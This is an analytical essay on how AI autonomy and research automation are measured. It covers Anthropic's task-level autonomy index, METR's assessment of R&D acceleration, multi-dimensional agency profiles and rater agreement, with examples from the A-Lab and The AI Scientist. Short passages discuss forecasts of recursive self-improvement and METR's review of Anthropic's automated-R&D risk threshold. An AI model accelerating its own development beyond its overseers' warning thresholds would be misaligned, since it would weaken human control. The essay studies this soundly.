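Anthropic's headline figure is the share of work at AL4 or above. An average would have given a very different impression. Suppose a company's research consists of 100 equal tasks, with 91 at AL3 and 9 at AL2, and a better model moves 26 of the tasks from AL3 to AL4. The share at AL4 or above rises from 0% to 26%, while the average level rises from 2.91 to 3.17.

| | Before | After |
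|---|---|---|
| Tasks at AL4 | 0 | 26 |
| Tasks at AL3 | 91 | 65 |
| Tasks at AL2 | 9 | 9 |
| Share at AL4 or above | 0% | 26% |
| Share at AL3 or above | 91% | 91% |
| Mean level | 2.91 | 3.17 |

The mean rises from (91 × 3 + 9 × 2) ÷ 100 = 2.91 to (26 × 4 + 65 × 3 + 9 × 2) ÷ 100 = 3.17. The company could describe this change in 26 tasks as AI going from leading none of its research to leading a quarter of it. A sceptic could reply that the average task had moved up by about a quarter of a level, and anyone who counted the tasks at AL3 or above would find no change. The "after" column resembles Anthropic's figures for August, but the "before" column is invented, and Anthropic's work in February may have been spread quite differently below AL4.

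The share is the safer figure on an ordinal scale because it doesn't depend on the size of the steps between levels. But someone has to choose the threshold, and changes that don't cross it don't affect the share. If 26 tasks at another company went from AL0 to AL3, AI would have taken over large parts of work that people used to do alone, but the share at AL4 would stay at 0%. The mean would rise by 0.78, three times as much as in the first company.

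The mean reflects that change because it weights every step from AL0 to AL4 equally. Nothing in the rubric supports this weighting. A manager might think the step from AL3 to AL4 matters most, because a person then stops directing the work closely. The simplest solution is to publish the share at every level for every date, so that readers can choose their own threshold.

Both figures also depend on how much each task counts. Suppose a team spends 60 hours a week writing code, 30 monitoring runs and 10 deciding what to try next, and AI leads only the coding. AI leads a third of the tasks, but 60% of the hours. If AI then cuts the team's coding time to 15 hours, its share drops to 27% (15 of 55 hours). Weighting tasks by the hours people currently spend on them can make successful automation look like a decline. Using the original hours avoids this, but those hours become less relevant as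 the work changes.

The writer Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extended Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors. The forecast depends on the shape of the curve. If the share of research Claude leads was 1% in February and 26% in August, a straight line through those points reaches 50% in about February 2027, while an S-shaped (logistic) curve reaches it in October 2026.

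Neither curve shows when people will stop being needed, because a person supervises work at AL4 by definition. The share at AL5 would show this, but it is still zero. A series of zeros has no trend to extend, so anyone forecasting full automation has to assume how fast tasks will move from AL4 to AL5, which nobody has yet observed.

### METR's assessment

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) instead assessed how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. Over 11 weeks, the non-profit's researchers examined benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people.

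METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration.

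The estimate depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks and models. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Comparing growth rates also assumes that a point near the top of the index represents as much progress as a point near the bottom. Averaging autonomy levels requires the same kind of assumption, although the assumption has more support for an index built from many test results than for a rubric with six grades.

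METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. On the simplest reading, if the pace has gone from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and Anthropic would have reached 1.2 without AI. METR thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. It saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next year, but it was not confident in this finding, and its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information.

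Readers can't check much of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks and the detailed description of the data. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. Much of that material had several plausible interpretations, so another group might have drawn different conclusions.

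Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. This is a reasonable concern, since METR worries about acceleration too. But the redactions also meant that the company with the most to gain or lose from the findings decided which evidence the public could see.

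The assessment did not audit the R&D Automation Index. The public summary of METR's data, which thezvi quotes, lists internal surveys, counts of code changes, spending on agents and documents about research that AI did autonomously, but it doesn't mention the index. METR's findings about acceleration may be correct even if the true share of AI-led work was 15% or 40% rather than 26%, and vice versa.

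### A larger share does not always mean faster progress

Ghaffary calls the 26% the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But the index measures who does the work, and a company can hand a lot of work to AI without gaining much speed, or get much faster while people still lead everything.

A short calculation shows why. Suppose the tasks in a project follow one another. If task *i* originally took a fraction *w*ᵢ of the total time, and AI makes it *s*ᵢ times as fast, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

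1 ÷ (*w*₁/*s*₁ + *w*₂/*s*₂ + …)

If AI leads tasks that used to take up 26 days of a 100-day project, and it finishes them instantly while nothing else changes, the project still takes 74 days, which is 1.35 times as fast. If people spend as long directing and checking the AI as they used to spend on those tasks, the project is no faster. If AI instead halves the time for every task without leading any of them, the project is twice as fast.

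On these assumptions, AI could not double the pace of research just by leading 26% of the work. Most of the increase would have to come from its help with the other tasks. This fits with Anthropic's staff telling METR that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people. However, the calculation leaves out that cheap agents let a company run many experiments at once that it would never have attempted before. The extra results may speed up progress even if no single project finishes sooner.

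The dates also suggest that research can speed up while AI leads very little of it. METR's faster period begins in October 2025, and four months later Claude still led less than 1% of Anthropic's research. METR's 1.9 estimate covers the whole period, so most of the acceleration may have come later, and some of the early acceleration probably had other causes. Still, any help AI gave in those first months came almost entirely from work below AL4, which the headline share doesn't count.

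Employees' own estimates are much higher than METR's. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with a previous model, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The formula can reconcile a large personal gain with a modest overall one. If half the time originally went to people's work and half to waiting for experiments, making people 12 times as fast would speed up the whole by 1 ÷ (0.5/12 + 0.5), or about 1.8 times. But METR found no sign that a shortage of computing power for experiments would significantly limit progress in the coming year, so the employees may have overestimated. The figure of 12 comes from interviews and informal polls on Slack. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026)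 had already judged that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

The same review criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility of AI substantially speeding up research before automating all of it. This matters for anyone who uses a task-by-task index as a warning. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a month before the index found no work at AL5.

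## The case for several measures in place of one level

Rating research task by task gives a company dozens of levels instead of one, but each is still a single number. A rating of AL4 for monitoring training runs leaves out whether the AI can shut down a computer cluster, how far ahead it plans and how it handles unexpected faults. Any of these could change without changing the level.

Some researchers therefore prefer a profile, a set of separate ratings for things that can vary independently. Volk and Abolhasani took this approach for laboratories, making autonomy one of seven things to report. The argument for profiles comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. One early advocate of profiles had helped write the ten-level scale of 1978.

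### Four functions instead of one scale

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) wrote *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* to help designers decide which functions of a system to automate and how far. They point out that automation changes people's work as well as taking over some of it. They separate four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Each can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic.

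Tom and colleagues' scheme puts the overnight machine at Level 2 overall whether it has lost its pumps or its software, but the two cases differ when the four functions are rated separately.

| Function | Everything works | Pumps broken | Software gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Detector measures the glow | Detector measures, student types in the result | Detector measures the glow |
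| Analysing it | Software updates its model | Software updates its model | Chemist studies the results |
| Selecting an action | Software picks the next mixture | Software picks the next mixture | Chemist writes out the recipes |
| Carrying it out | Pumps mix the liquids | Student mixes the liquids | Pumps mix the liquids |

Separate ratings describe a system better, but they may still predict little about the people who use it. Jamieson and Skraaning later agreed with another human-factors researcher, Kaber, that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They argued that research should move from artificial settings to the problems that designers of real systems face.

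### Advice to abandon levels

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) advised the US Department of Defense (DoD) to stop using levels of autonomy. The board is a committee that independently advises the Secretary of Defense. Its task force had reviewed many department-funded studies of autonomy levels and found that the armed services were spending time and money on competing definitions.

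One objection was that a drone has no single level. It may follow a planned route by itself while a person interprets the camera images, and the division of work may change for landing. The task force concluded that a system can be at several levels at once.

The task force's other main objection was to using levels as a plan for development. Engineers who aim for the next level concentrate on what the computer can do, and may neglect the tools that let operators see whether it is doing what they want. The task force thought this produced brittle designs, which work well in expected conditions but fail in others and need extra staff to compensate. It reported that 170 people often supported a single combat air patrol of unmanned aircraft. But it attributed that number to demand, which had grown from an expected 20 patrol orbits to 85 around the clock, so the example doesn't show that levels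 were to blame.

The task force also thought that engineers had misread Sheridan's levels, treating them as a series of increasingly difficult stages when he had meant them to describe how a person and a machine were interacting at a given moment. The case against levels therefore doesn't fully support the advice to abandon them, because a laboratory that uses levels to record who chose each experiment on a particular day avoids most of these problems.

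The Defense Science Board proposed that designers examine a system from three angles instead of assigning it a level. The first is which functions to automate for each user, from the vehicle's operator to the mission commander. The second is how the division of work should change during a mission. The third is a set of five trade-offs, such as optimal performance in familiar conditions against resilience in unfamiliar ones. In a laboratory, software that finds the best recipe fastest when every reagent is pure might be the last to detect a contaminated bottle. This approach helps people building a laboratory, but it produces no grades, so it can't help a funder compare two finished ones.

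Bradshaw and colleagues rejected the idea that autonomy has a single dimension in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013). They distinguish self-sufficiency, the ability to manage without help, from self-directedness, the freedom to act without outside control. One sample-handling robot might be able to run alone for a week, but have to ask permission before every experiment. Another might be allowed to run any experiment, but jam every hour. A rater could reasonably put both in the middle of a single scale, although the first needs looser rules and the second needs repairs. *Separating Capability from Permission* makes much the same distinction for AI agents.

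The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) led work on Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS), a framework with three axes: mission complexity (how demanding the job is), environmental complexity (how difficult the surroundings are), and human independence (how little the system relies on people). Unlike the driving levels, ALFUS rates the surroundings separately. A driverless airport shuttle is high on human independence and low on the other two axes, while a bomb-disposal robot that an operator steers through rubble is low on human independence and high on the other two.

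### Dimensions of agency

Researchers who study AI agents have mostly used profiles to describe agency, of which autonomy is one part. Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) proposed four dimensions:

- goal complexity, or how hard and how varied the goals are that a system can achieve;
- environmental complexity, or how complicated the settings are in which it can achieve them;
- adaptability, or how well it responds to circumstances nobody foresaw;
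- independent execution, or how reliably it achieves its goals with little supervision.

Chan and colleagues (2023), who were concerned with the harms that such systems might cause, chose four others:

- underspecification, or how far a system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so;
- directness of impact, or how far its actions affect the world without a person in between;
- goal-directedness, or how far it behaves as if it were pursuing a particular objective;
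- long-term planning, or how far its decisions depend on one another over a long period.

In *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, Bent (2025) sees considerable overlap between the two lists and pairs independent execution with directness of impact. But a system can have one without the other. An agent that spends a month designing a drug trial unsupervised executes its task independently, but it has no direct impact if doctors decide whether to run the trial. A simple controller that opens a valve has a direct impact, though it may need an engineer to supervise it constantly.

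Bent's own scheme has five dimensions. Environmental interaction covers how well a system perceives, understands and changes its surroundings. Three others, learning and adaptation, autonomy, and goal-directed behaviour, are similar to dimensions on the other lists. The fifth, temporal coherence, is how consistent a system's memory, context and intentions remain over time. A research agent that forgot within days why it had rejected a hypothesis would lack it. Bent also counts a system as an agent only if it has a lasting effect on its environment, pursues goals through several steps and keeps track of the state of its surroundings between interactions.

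### Four grades for one agent

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) go further than these lists by grading each dimension from 0 to 5. They define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control, and efficacy as the ability to perceive and affect an environment. Goal complexity is how complicated an agent's goals can be, whether it forms them or only pursues them, and generality is the range of roles and tasks in which it works well.

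| Grade | Autonomy | Efficacy (examples) | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as a person dictates | Can only observe | Has no goal, so is not an agent | Can do no task |
| 1 | Does one task alone | Minor effect within a simulation | Pursues a single goal fairly directly | Masters one task, such as one game |
| 2 | Does several tasks while a person stays ready to take over | Minor effect through people | Pursues a single goal through a more complex series of actions | Masters a family of related tasks |
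| 3 | Does most tasks, with a person's input on critical decisions | Minor effect on the physical world | Breaks a complex goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Works in domains that need different mental abilities |
| 4 | Does all tasks in certain circumstances, with human oversight outside them | Substantial effect on the physical world | Balances and sequences many subgoals, some of them difficult | Works in most domains of human thought |
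| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight | Near-complete control of a physical environment | Also creates its own goals without limit and interprets vague ones | Can do every kind of human mental work |

Laboratory tasks can illustrate the grades of goal complexity. Keeping a water bath at 37 degrees is a grade 1 goal. Finding the brightest mixture through hundreds of experiments is grade 2, because it is still one goal but takes a longer series of choices. At grade 3, an agent might split "test this alloy" into making a sample, measuring it and writing a report. At grade 4, it might develop a battery that has to be cheap, safe and long-lasting, where progress on one aim can undo progress on another. At grade 5, it could be told to "do something useful about batteries" and decide what that should mean.

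Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest several ways to measure goal complexity. One is the length of the plan, judged by how long people need for comparable tasks. Another is the length of the shortest possible description of the goal and of what would count as achieving it. The second measure seems unreliable, because "Prove this conjecture" takes one line to state but may take a century to do, while an order for 500 items of glassware fills ten pages but takes a clerk less than a morning to place.

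*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* describes a practical use for each of its four dimensions. Autonomy determines how closely people need to watch an agent. Efficacy determines how much harm the agent could do, and therefore what safety measures it needs. Goal complexity affects how hard it is to check whether the agent is doing what its users want, and generality helps to decide whether rules for one industry are enough. A single level would have to represent all four, even though they call for different precautions.

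Their own examples, all older systems, test how independently the dimensions vary.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude have the same autonomy but differ by two grades on every other dimension, so an autonomy level alone would hide most of the difference between them. The Waymo car is the most autonomous of the four systems but is less general than either language model. However, no system ranks above another on efficacy but below it on goal complexity. Four systems are too few to show that these two dimensions are correlated, but the examples don't show that they vary independently either.

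Efficacy also combines the strength of an agent's effect with the type of environment it acts on, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe separately. Except for systems that only observe, the grade is the strength, scored from 1 to 3, plus 0 for a simulated environment, 1 for one the agent can affect only through people, and 2 for a physical one. Complete control of a simulation therefore gets the same grade as a small effect on the physical world. Tom and colleagues' overall level has the same drawback. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the grid initial guidance and say its weights may need adjusting.

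### Activity that nobody asked for

Presgraves (2026), in *The Autonomous Agency Scale*, argues that even these frameworks miss something, because they describe how agents behave once somebody has given them a task. An agent might work brilliantly for a week and then do nothing until the next request. Presgraves, an independent researcher, rates systems on seven dimensions:

- cognitive autonomy: processing information and producing ideas without a prompt;
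- temporal persistence: keeping memory and identity from one session to the next;
- environmental agency: noticing surroundings, adapting to them and using tools;
- social agency: starting contact with people, modelling their emotions and enforcing boundaries;
- creative agency: producing and publishing new work unasked;
- self-awareness: modelling its own abilities and state;
- goal formation: dividing up tasks, setting objectives and planning for the long term.

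Level 0 systems are inert, and level 1 systems only respond to triggers. Level 2 systems follow rules or a schedule, level 3 systems adapt to context, and level 4 systems start activity from their own internal state. Level 5 systems set and revise their own goals.

Every dimension gets two scores. The Active score covers work that a user has started, and the Ambient score covers periods when the system has no user and no task. The overnight machine's work would count only toward its Active score, because the chemist gave it the task before going home.

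To reach level 4 in the Ambient band, a system must pass what Presgraves calls the Idle-Gap Test. The rater removes every prompt, schedule and outside event, then checks whether the system still acts. A program that searches for new papers at midnight because someone scheduled it stays at level 2. Regular wake-ups don't disqualify a system if they only give it time to compute and its internal state determines what it does.

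Presgraves scored six systems. Claude Code, Manus and Hermes, which are agents built for tasks, averaged between 2.29 and 2.43 in the Active band and between 0.57 and 1.86 in the Ambient band. Everything these three agents did while idle was scheduled. Only Airi, a companion system, passed the test, averaging 3.71 in the Active band and 3.86 in the Ambient band.

Presgraves also developed Airi and was the only rater. He discloses this and warns that a developer's investment in a system can bias the score. He observed Airi for about eleven months but rated the other five systems mainly from documents and product behaviour. He admits that he developed the dimensions alongside the systems he first meant to score, so a high score may partly reflect a system's resemblance to the scale's model of an agent. Nobody has measured how closely different raters would agree.

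Airi's lead depends heavily on the exception for regular wake-ups, because Airi uses a timer. According to Presgraves, a rater who rejected the exception would cap the affected Ambient scores at 2. If the cap applied to all six dimensions where Airi scored 4, its Ambient average would fall from 3.86 to 2.14, only slightly above Hermes at 1.86. Presgraves accepts that these averages assume equal steps between levels and weight every dimension equally, and considers the separate scores more meaningful.

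The Active band also has a weakness, because Presgraves has no strict test there to separate self-direction from elaborate rule-following. His level 4 for environmental agency requires a system to act on its surroundings without task prompts. Yet he gives all three task agents a 4 for managing files, running code and directing other agents during tasks that users started. These actions look closer to his level 3, which requires a system to choose tools to suit a given task.

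### A difference in kind

In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) object on legal grounds to describing autonomy in degrees, as the EU's AI Act does when it refers to systems with "varying levels of autonomy". The two postgraduate researchers compared eleven legal, policy and industry definitions of agentic AI with technical documents from six developers. They call thinking in degrees a fallacy, because an agent differs from a chatbot in how engineers build it.

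A chatbot stops after producing text, while an agent works in a loop. A surrounding program reads the model's text as an instruction, carries it out with a tool such as a database, and returns the result to the model, repeating the cycle until it reaches a stopping condition. Osmond and Jego conclude that the law should address what developers put in this loop, such as which tools the model can use and what data it can reach. They warn that a rule covering only agents at Level 4 or 5 could exempt a Level 3 agent with the same loop and access.

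The warning is useful, but degrees are still needed. Adding a loop changes what kind of system it is, but the loop can run for three steps or three thousand, and the system can wait for approval before every action, some actions or none. The two agents that reviewed studies of night work had the same architecture but very different supervision. Osmond and Jego define autonomy as the absence of a human confirmation step before the program acts, which is close to what Feng, McDonald and Zhang grade. Osmond and Jego also use degrees themselves when they describe some systems as "highly agentic" and others as having very limited agency.

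### What a single level does better

Despite these objections, a ladder keeps its main advantage, which is that people can remember it and act on it. A driver can learn that a Level 2 car needs constant attention without studying seven dimensions. Liu and colleagues cite the driving levels as evidence that such a scale can be a basis for regulation and industry practice where safety is critical. A rule needs a threshold, and "Level 3 and above" is easier to write into a contract than a condition on four separate grades. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profile also consists of four ladders, and they adapted the one for autonomy from the driving levels.

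A single scale of levels also gives researchers a direction. Beal and Rogers' levels pointed synthetic biologists towards connecting the stages of their work, which was where they were stuck. The Defense Science Board's criticism applies when the next level isn't what users need. For instance, many of the experimentalists in Hung and colleagues' survey wanted to keep some of the tasks they would lose at a higher level.

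Profiles are also bad for ranking systems. Without deciding how much each dimension matters, a reader can rank one system above another only if it is at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. This rule ranks three of the six possible pairs among Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four examples. Claude ranks above AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5, and the Waymo car ranks above AlphaGo. The rule can't determine whether the Waymo car is more agentic than Claude, because the car is higher on autonomy and efficacy but lower on generality.

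The problem gets worse as dimensions multiply. If two systems differ on *k* independent dimensions, and each is equally likely to be ahead on any of them, the chance that one is ahead on all of them is

2 × (½)*ᵏ*

If two systems are equally likely to lead on each dimension, independently of the other dimensions, the chance that one system leads on all of them is 1 in 8 for four dimensions, 1 in 64 for seven and 1 in 2,048 for twelve. Independence is the main reason for using a profile of separate scores, but it also makes systems harder to rank. If the dimensions usually rise together, ranking is easy, but a single level would lose little information.

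Comparing one profile scheme with another is even harder. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give ChatGPT-3.5 a middling grade for goal complexity, though they acknowledge that some of their examples may be only "proto-agents". Bent's minimum requirements exclude basic chatbots, so ChatGPT-3.5 might get no profile under that scheme.

Developers can game a profile of several measures, just as they can game a single level. For example, a robot that substantially affects the physical world would receive grade 4 for efficacy. If its developer hired someone to press a button before each action, the developer could claim that the robot now affected the world only through a person, which would lower the grade to 3. That person might approve every action without looking. A developer can also advertise only its product's best dimension, or design a scheme with dimensions that suit the product.

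One compromise is to measure several things and derive a single grade from them by a published rule, as Liu and colleagues do with their risk tiers. Grading by the highest score keeps a serious risk from being averaged away, but it can put many systems in the top tier. If an agent had an independent 10% chance of a high score on each of the twelve dimensions, its chance of at least one high score would be 1 − 0.9¹², or 72%. Long-term memory alone earns a high score, so an assistant that remembers its user's reading list would be in the same tier as an agent that moves money without supervision. Both would need third-party validation under the framework, and the validator would need the twelve scores to tell which one can move money.

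## Whether different scales give the same system the same level

A funder comparing two research systems will often find that their levels come from different scales. Those levels are comparable only if both scales would give the same system the same level. Two systems are documented well enough to check this: the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley that makes inorganic powders, and The AI Scientist, a program that runs machine-learning experiments and writes papers about them.

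### How the A-Lab works

Calculations can predict new materials much faster than chemists can make them. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) built the A-Lab to narrow this gap and describe it in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*. They gave it 57 target compounds, including oxides and phosphates, that calculations predicted to be stable or very nearly so. For each target, the A-Lab had to find a recipe in which the target made up more than half of the product.

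Robotic arms move samples between three stations. The first weighs and mixes the starting powders, the second heats them in one of four furnaces, and the third grinds the product and measures how it scatters X-rays. The scattering pattern depends on how the atoms are arranged, so software can use it to estimate which compounds are present and in what proportions.

A model trained on published recipes suggested up to five for each target, by analogy with similar materials, and another model suggested a temperature. If all the recipes failed, a planning program called ARROWS³ identified which pairs of substances had reacted on the way to the wrong product, then looked for starting powders that would avoid those reactions. In one case, a calcium iron phosphate was forming through two compounds that released only 0.008 electronvolts per atom when they turned into the target. ARROWS³ found a route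 through a different compound that released 0.077, and the yield rose by about 70%.

The A-Lab ran for 17 days and tested 353 recipes. According to the corrected version of the paper, it made 36 of its 57 targets. Thirty of those came from the recipes based on published work, and only six needed ARROWS³. Several scales grade the A-Lab highly because of its closed loop, which accounts for a sixth of its successes.

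A screening program listed 146 candidates that should survive in air, and people picked the 57 whose starting powders were easy to get. People also loaded the powders and crucibles, cleaned the sample holders, dealt with hardware faults, and analysed X-ray patterns that the software couldn't fit well.

### The dispute over what it made

The A-Lab paper originally claimed that the lab had made 41 new materials from 58 targets, or 43 with some human help. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined all 43 and concluded that none was new. They were impressed by the robots and the recipes, and blamed the way the software had identified the products for the error.

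Much of the argument is about whether the crystals were ordered. In an ordered crystal containing two metals, each metal has its own set of positions, while in a disordered one the two share the same positions at random. The database that supplied the targets contains only ordered crystals. Leeman and colleagues think that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably disordered versions that chemists already knew. X-rays may not reveal the difference, especially if atoms of the two metals have similar numbers of electrons.

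Leeman and colleagues attributed other patterns to mixtures of known compounds. A close match between the measured pattern and the target shows only that the target could explain the pattern. A chemist claiming a new material also has to rule out known compounds, and Leeman and colleagues judged that software could not yet do this reliably.

Robert Palgrave, one of the critics, first published his objections on X. In December 2023, Gerbrand Ceder, who co-wrote the A-Lab paper, replied on LinkedIn with more data that he said confirmed the results. According to Chemistry World, he accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better than the software, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

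In 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published *Author Correction*, which explained that by "novel" they had meant new to the A-Lab's software and not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound because it had been included in the software's training data by mistake. They reanalysed the other 40 reported successes by hand, confirming 36 and calling four inconclusive, and reviewers checked this reanalysis.

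The correction only partly settles the dispute, because the two groups count successes differently. Szymanski and colleagues count a partly disordered version of a target as a success, whereas Leeman and colleagues would call the same powder a known material. They also still disagree about some of the evidence. Szymanski and colleagues say that none of the 36 patterns can be fitted satisfactorily without the target, which is hard to reconcile with the mixtures of known compounds that the critics report. The figure of 36 is the best available count of targets made, but it does not show how many were discoveries.

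### Level 5 or Level 3

Le Houx cites the A-Lab as a demonstration of the BASE scale's Level 5, which requires a system to form its own hypotheses. He writes that the A-Lab's scientific loop runs entirely without human supervision. The A-Lab's developers made a weaker claim of "minimal human intervention" and listed the jobs that people did.

Whether the A-Lab meets the definition depends on what counts as a hypothesis. ARROWS³ predicted which reactions would lead to a target, and the A-Lab revised those predictions using its growing record of 88 reactions between pairs of substances. That is a fair case for Level 5. But the main claim being tested, that these 57 compounds could exist, came from calculations and from the people who chose the list.

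King describes the A-Lab without giving it a level. It closely fits his Level 3, because people set both its question and its search space. To reach a higher level, it would have to choose its own questions.

The fixed search space limited what the A-Lab could make. Slow reactions hindered 11 of the 17 targets it failed to make. Chemists usually deal with a slow reaction by heating the powder for longer or at a higher temperature, or by grinding it again halfway through, but the planning program could not choose any of these. Szymanski and colleagues then reground the failed products by hand, heated them to higher temperatures and obtained two more targets. A system that could change its own methods might have tried this early on.

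The choice of targets also raises the question of what counts as part of the A-Lab. The screening program runs by itself once a person has set its criteria, and only the final check on which powders were available was manual. If the developers automated that check and connected the program to the robots, they could say that the A-Lab chose its own targets, even though the robots and the chemistry would be the same. A rater using King's scale would then have to decide whether picking compounds from a database amounts to forming a question.

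On Tom and colleagues' grid, the A-Lab seems to earn a 3 for hardware, because people mostly restock and maintain it, and a 2 for software, because people set the search space. The software score keeps it below Level 5. Beal and Rogers' scale, written for synthetic biology, allows a person to set the goals and receive the results at Level 5. A rater who treated the list of targets as the goal could therefore put the A-Lab at Level 5, in agreement with Le Houx.

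### L4 or L2

Lu and colleagues released The AI Scientist in 2024. A person gives it a topic and a template containing working code to build on. It then writes a manuscript, which an automated reviewer scores. Its developers released the code, prompts, random seeds and run records, so outsiders can examine it much more closely than most systems of its kind.

Ding and colleagues place The AI Scientist at L4, while *AutoResearch AI* places it at L2.

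Both surveys recognise that the program doesn't make the final judgement on its own work. Ding and colleagues place it at L4 and record this limit by labelling its loop mechanical, while *AutoResearch AI* keeps it at L2 because of the limit.

The disagreement is therefore about how much validation authority should affect the level, and more facts about The AI Scientist would not resolve it. Each scale also gives the program's successor, AI Scientist-v2, the same level it gave the original, even though v2 relies less on a human-provided template.

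### The two systems side by side

Only three of the grades below are published. Those in italics come from applying each definition to the published descriptions, and another rater might apply the definitions differently.

| Scale | A-Lab | The AI Scientist | What mainly decides the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le Houx (BASE), 0–5 | 5 | *Not applicable* | How much of the thinking in a physical experiment the system does |
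| Tom and colleagues, 0–5 | *At most 4* | *Not applicable* | Physical work, choice of experiments and search space |
| King, 0–5 | *3* | *3 or 4* | Freedom to choose the question |
| Ding and colleagues, 0–5 | *4, probably validated* | 4, mechanical | Whether results determine the next step |
| *AutoResearch AI*, 0–4 | *2, arguably 3* | 2 | Who verifies the work |
| Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 1–5 | *4 or 5* | *5* | What the user can do during a run |

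The A-Lab and The AI Scientist each range from level 2 to level 5 across the scales. Some of that spread comes from numbering, since *AutoResearch AI* stops at 4 and most of the others stop at 5. Stretching its levels to fit a longer scale would not make them comparable, because levels are ordinal and the steps between them have no known size.

Comparing how the scales rank the two systems is a fairer test, and the rankings may differ. The AI Scientist proposes its own ideas within a topic, so it might reach King's Level 4, one level above the A-Lab. But King also says that the AI Scientist's insights stay close to the code it starts from, and a rater who gave that more weight would put both systems at Level 3. The A-Lab would rank higher under Ding and colleagues' distinction between loops, because its measurement of a real powder determines the next experiment.

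Even that advantage is open to question. The powder is outside the software, but the software interprets its X-ray pattern, and the dispute was about that interpretation. A laboratory can include a physical check and still misread the result. Ding and colleagues don't grade the A-Lab, but they make a similar point about it in their background discussion.

The A-Lab is hardest to place on *AutoResearch AI*'s scale. For 17 days it chose, abandoned and continued lines of work without routine approval, as L3 requires. But L3 also requires results that are credible without routine human checks, and people rechecked the A-Lab's patterns by hand. Four successes turned out to be inconclusive, so L2 seems the better fit. A scale that covers only the steps from loading the powders to measuring the product would exclude this later checking.

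The user-role scale places the two systems close together for a different reason. Once a run of The AI Scientist starts, its user does little but watch. The A-Lab's users have nearly as little to do with the science, although they may have to interpret a difficult pattern. The scale leaves out who picked the topic or targets and who checks the results afterward.

### Whether two raters would agree

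Two people can also disagree while using the same scale. The simplest way to measure this is to have them grade the same systems independently and count how often they match. But some matches would happen by chance, so statisticians often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two raters grade 100 laboratories and match on 60, so *p*ₒ is 0.6. Each of them gives Level 1 to 10% of the laboratories, Level 2 to 40%, Level 3 to 30% and Level 4 to 20%. If they had handed out those levels at random, both would have chosen Level 1 in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases, Level 2 in 16%, Level 3 in 9% and Level 4 in 4%. That makes 30%, so *p*ₑ is 0.3 and

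κ = (0.6 − 0.3) ÷ (1 − 0.3) ≈ 0.43

The raters' agreement had a κ of 0.43, on a scale where 0 means they agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 means they always agree.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when nearly all systems are at one level, as *AutoResearch AI* suggests is true of current AI scientists. If two raters each put 90% of systems at L2 and 10% at L3, they will agree 82% of the time by chance. If their observed agreement is 85%, κ is only (0.85 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17.

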